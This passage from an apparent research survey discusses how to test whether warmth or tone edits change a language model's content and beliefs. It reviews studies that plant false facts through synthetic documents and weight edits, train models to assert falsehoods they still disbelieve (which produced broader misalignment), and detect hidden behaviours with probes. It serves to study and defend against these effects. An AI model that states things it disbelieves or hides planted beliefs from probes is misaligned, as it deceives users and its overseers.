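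The higher a search's detection rate, the more an empty result lowers the chance of a hidden content change. Suppose that 30% of tone edits also change some content, and that the search raises a false alarm for 10% of the edits that don't. If the search catches 90% of the content changes, an empty result lowers the chance of a hidden change from 30% to about 5%. If it catches 20%, the chance falls only to about 28%.

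Developers could measure the detection rate by planting changes themselves:

1. Write a set of warm training replies, and have clinicians confirm that they make the same claims as the plain ones.
2. Make many copies of the set and plant one small change in most of them. One copy might drop "possible" from 1% of the medical replies, and another might give the wrong dose for a single drug. Leave the other copies alone.
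3. Mix in enough unrelated text to avoid the exaggerated traces of narrow training.
4. Train a model on each copy, and check by direct questioning that it learned the planted change.
5. Give the models to investigators who don't know which ones contain a change, and fix their method and time in advance.
6. Count how many changes they find, and how many they report in models that have none.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested crosscoders on artificial data instead of language models. They generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models, and counted how many of those 102 each kind of crosscoder recovered. Their own design recovered more than the standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues ran a similar test on 56 models with hidden behaviours, and the best tool missed about two in five. None of these studies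 tested a tone edit with planted content changes.

The number of planted changes needed is manageable. If investigators found 45 of 50, the detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. But that rate would apply only to changes like the planted ones. A developer who plants wrong doses learns how often the search finds wrong doses, while a real edit might cause a change nobody thought to plant. Accidental side effects may also be harder to find than changes a model learned directly from its training data.

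The labs with the most experience of these methods don't rely on them alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey says Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that should prove useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

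## Tests of whether a belief survived

A developer can't conclude that an edit changed any of a model's beliefs just because a new feature appeared, or that they all survived just because the truth direction stayed stable. The developer first has to decide what would count as a belief in a language model. Philosophers disagree about whether to look for beliefs inside a system or in its pattern of behavior.

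### Belief as a representation inside the model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether an internal representation, such as a truth direction, is belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the representation should mostly mark true statements as true. A direction that tracks how formal a sentence is would fail, because "Paris is in Peru" is as formal as "Paris is in France".
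- **Coherence.** A statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and two statements with the same meaning should get the same one. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found a failure in a well-known truth probe. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.
- **Uniformity.** One way of reading the representation should work for every subject. A direction that separates true from false comparisons of numbers, but not true from false statements about cities, would fail.
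- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and its advice never changes, the representation fails.

No single criterion is enough. For example, on any list of settled facts, every true statement is also easy to check online, so a direction that represents "true and easy to check online" would pass the accuracy test.

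Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations because they think its behaviour provides little evidence of them. Economists can learn what people believe by paying them for correct forecasts, but this doesn't work on a model, which can't spend money. Researchers can, however, read all of a model's activations. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because researchers can watch models use tools and write software.

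The criteria also apply to one model at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights. So the criteria could show that the original and edited models both have beliefs about pneumonia, but not that they have the same ones. To compare those beliefs, a developer would have to find a representation that meets the criteria in both models and use it to score the same facts in each.

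### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists conclude that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. Interpretationists hold a related view, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies to language models. Roughly, a system has certain beliefs if assuming that it is rational and holds them explains its behaviour simply and predicts what it would do in many other circumstances.

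A standard objection to dispositionalism about belief is that people can hide their beliefs, as when a Muscovite in 1937 thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can reply that this person would speak up if the political climate changed. This suggests testing whether an edited model kept a belief by asking it the same question in settings that don't call for the new way of speaking.

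Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the four criteria can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as good enough to act on. A doctor might treat every bad cough as pneumonia during an outbreak without believing that every patient has it. A representation of what the doctor accepts could be coherent, cover many subjects and guide action. The difference shows only when circumstances vary, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference.

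Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the behavioural view into a measurement. In one of three tests, they gave models the records of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each. Some asked how likely chronic kidney disease was, some whether to test for it, and some whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

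log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend on the question but not on the patient. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

This could distinguish a change in a model's belief from a change in how the model acts on it. For example, a model with a = 0 and b = 4 recommends the kidney test 84% of the time for a patient with z = 0.6. If an edit lowers a to −4 but leaves z alone, that rate falls to 8%. The model still assigns the disease a probability above one half, but it now recommends the test more than half the time only when z is above about 0.73.

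Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of z. If an edit adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every stated probability but changes no decisions, their method will report that z rose and every a fell to compensate. The same answers would also fit a model that kept its beliefs and only learned to state higher probabilities. The bets can help distinguish these explanations only if the model follows the stated odds, which weaker models often didn't do.

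The two views of belief agree about many edits. If an edit suppresses the doubt about pneumonia in everything the model does, neither view counts the trace left in its early layers as a belief, because the trace fails the criterion of use and no behaviour reveals it. The views could disagree about an edit that preserved all behaviour but replaced one general truth direction with a separate mechanism for each subject. On the behavioural view, nothing has changed, but by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria the model no longer has a uniform representation of truth. They accept that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant partly to help researchers find what they are looking for.

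### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, drew on both views. They planted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time, and measured how deeply the model believed them. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

- false events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
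- conceivable but false events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The study compared three ways of planting a fact. The first was the best of 20 persuasive system prompts. The second, AlphaEdit, alters selected weights to link a subject to a new object. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

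To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had it criticise a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they applied truth probes.

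| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and reasoning | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Scrutiny and challenge | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Passed, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Passed, except for the most egregious facts |
| Probe trained to spot planted falsehoods | Detected | Detected | Missed the most plausible facts |

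The system prompt results show the risk of relying on one kind of test. The prompts made the model use the false facts in its work, and an ordinary truth probe scored those facts as true, yet the model often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a fact was true. The model did well on direct questions but badly when they asked it to examine its own reasoning.

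Even after training on synthetic documents, the model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could pick it out as an error when asked to criticise a text. The false fact's plausibility, measured by the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, explained around 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Making the training documents more varied hardly changed results on direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of generality. Direct questions can therefore miss differences in how widely a model uses a fact in its reasoning.

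For the last test in the table, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller Llama with 20 true and 20 false planted facts. They trained probes to tell planted falsehoods from truths, then tried each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. The probes caught most of the other falsehoods, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected a trace of that wording.

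Passing much of the battery may not be enough for some purposes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the battery to test planted beliefs about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Those beliefs did not protect models from the wider misalignment that training on reward hacking can cause.

### Turning the tests round

These tests ask whether a new belief took hold. A developer could use them to ask whether the old ones outlasted an edit:

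1. Choose facts that the original model believes deeply, along with some matters on which it is uncertain. Correct answers aren't enough to identify them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) starts from facts that models get right every time and tests neighbouring questions too, because some of these facts may still be fragile.
2. Give both models tasks that depend on each fact without mentioning it. After a report of possible pneumonia, does the edited model still suggest another scan?
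3. Challenge each fact in both models, and compare how often they give it up. For a warmth edit, the challenges should include sad users who suggest a wrong answer.
4. Where the edited model now says something different, tell it to ignore its recent training and say what it really believes. If the old answer returns and holds up, the belief probably survived.
5. Add the fact-by-fact comparison with truth probes, and run all the other tests on its control model too.

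Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers. That is reasonable when looking for a clear new belief, but a test of whether an old belief survived would need different scoring, because discarding ambiguous answers could hide its loss. If the original model answers 95 of 100 questions clearly and gets 90 right, it scores 94.7%. If the edited model answers only 60 clearly and gets 57 right, it scores 95% despite giving 33 fewer right answers. The source that a model gives for an answer also matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts an answer as a failure if the model attributes the fact to its instructions instead of stating it as its own knowledge. By the same standard, "doctors say it may be pneumonia" would be weaker evidence of a surviving belief than "it may be pneumonia".

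Sturgeon and colleagues have come closest to running such a battery on a change of style. They trained models to speak as historical figures and probed them. They also had each model assert one of its character's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 answers in character, the larger Llama stood by these claims 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. It often took a claim back while staying in character. More intensive character training raised the figures to 62% and 70%. Models trained that way also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

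The lightly trained models defended true statements only 65% of the time, so backing down is weak evidence of disbelief. A developer would need the original model's rate for comparison. The behaviour and the probes agreed to some extent. Models defended claims with a probe score one standard deviation above average 27% of the time, compared with 7% for claims one standard deviation below.

### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

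In role-play, a model is openly acting. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead trained models to state falsehoods in their ordinary voice, to find out whether a model that still believes the truth becomes misaligned more broadly.

The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a smaller model's mildest wrong answer was Madrid, and its worst was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels and trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. They then asked the copies open-ended questions from research on emergent misalignment, unrelated to the training. When the training answers were about maths,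 the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

Three measures of what the trained models believed gave different results:

- **Generated answers.** On new questions, the models' answers were about as wrong as the ones in their training data.
- **Multiple choice.** Given the true answer and one answer from each level of wrongness, the models still put more probability on the truth. The researchers rotated the options, so a preference for a particular letter couldn't explain this.
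- **Truth probe.** As the training answers became more wrong, the probe became less able to tell them from true ones.

These measures can disagree because they depend on different parts of what a model does. Training directly rewarded false answers to open questions. The multiple-choice test shows the model the true answer and requires only a letter in response. Training never used that format, so the old preference could survive there. The probe uses only activations, which training can shift without changing which option the model picks.

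### Surviving belief in a single fact

In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time. They used 12 facts that the original model clearly believed, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. For each fact, Qwen3.6-27B answered 120 questions under instructions to rely on a false version, such as that Remain won, and never to admit that it was false. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the model on the answers. They trained a control model on answers based on the true version.

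They measured what remained of the old belief with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated text

If the probe's scores average 1.2 for true statements about Brexit and 0.3 for false ones, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the surviving belief is (1.2 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.8. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.9 with the same standard deviation, it is −1, meaning the false statements now score higher than the true ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results for different facts comparable.

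All the trained models asserted their false fact, but those that retained more belief in the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on questions from emergent misalignment research and 0.77 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The researchers also planted each fact in an "immersive" way, using instructions that described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences, instead of telling the model to answer falsely. Most of the resulting models had a surviving belief below zero. On 11 of the 12 facts, the immersive models were less misaligned than the models trained on the instructed answers, even though both kinds made the same false claim. The immersive models were less misaligned even at equal levels of surviving belief, so belief as the probe measures it can't fully explain the difference.

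The usual checks would have missed the difference. For the two facts examined most closely, scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within about a point of the original model's. Two content filters flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any false dataset.

### Does the surviving belief cause the harm?

With only twelve facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The 0.96 correlation probably uses only 11 facts, because the paper later describes it as excluding Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

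The correlation also has other possible explanations. The facts a model held most firmly at the start may both survive best and take the most disruptive training to contradict. Subliminal learning may also play a part. The instructed answers came from the same model under a hidden instruction to deceive, a setup close to the one in which lists of numbers passed on a preference for cats, so the trained model may have picked up the deceptiveness along with the false fact. This would help explain why the immersive answers did less harm, but it would explain the differences between facts only if lying about a firmly held fact leaves a stronger trace. Training on instructed answers written by an unrelated model would help check for subliminal learning.

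The biggest difficulty is that the probe may track something other than belief. In the first experiment, worse training answers made truth and falsehood harder for the probe to tell apart, and misalignment rose. In the second, misalignment was greatest where the probe could still tell them apart well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both as cases of internal inconsistency, but their evidence for it is the multiple-choice answers in the first experiment and the probe in the second. If the probe were the only measure of belief, the two experiments would support opposite conclusions.

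Still, the study and the role-play results together suggest that the idea of an unchanged belief is meaningful, since a model can learn to say something new while several other measures still favour what it believed before. But a developer would gain little from proving only that beliefs survived, because a model that tells everyone Remain won the referendum, while still representing Leave's victory as true, has kept its belief and changed the content of its answer.

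Such a model may also be worse than one whose belief has changed. If a warmth edit removes "possible" from a diagnosis while the model remains unsure, the model learns to express more confidence than it has. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does the opposite, training a model to hedge in line with its confidence. Nobody has shown that dropping hedges causes broader misalignment, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used outright falsehoods rather than missing hedges. Still, a developer who finds that a model remains unsure while answering confidently should treat the mismatch as a possible fault in the edit and test the model's honesty on subjects unrelated to medicine.
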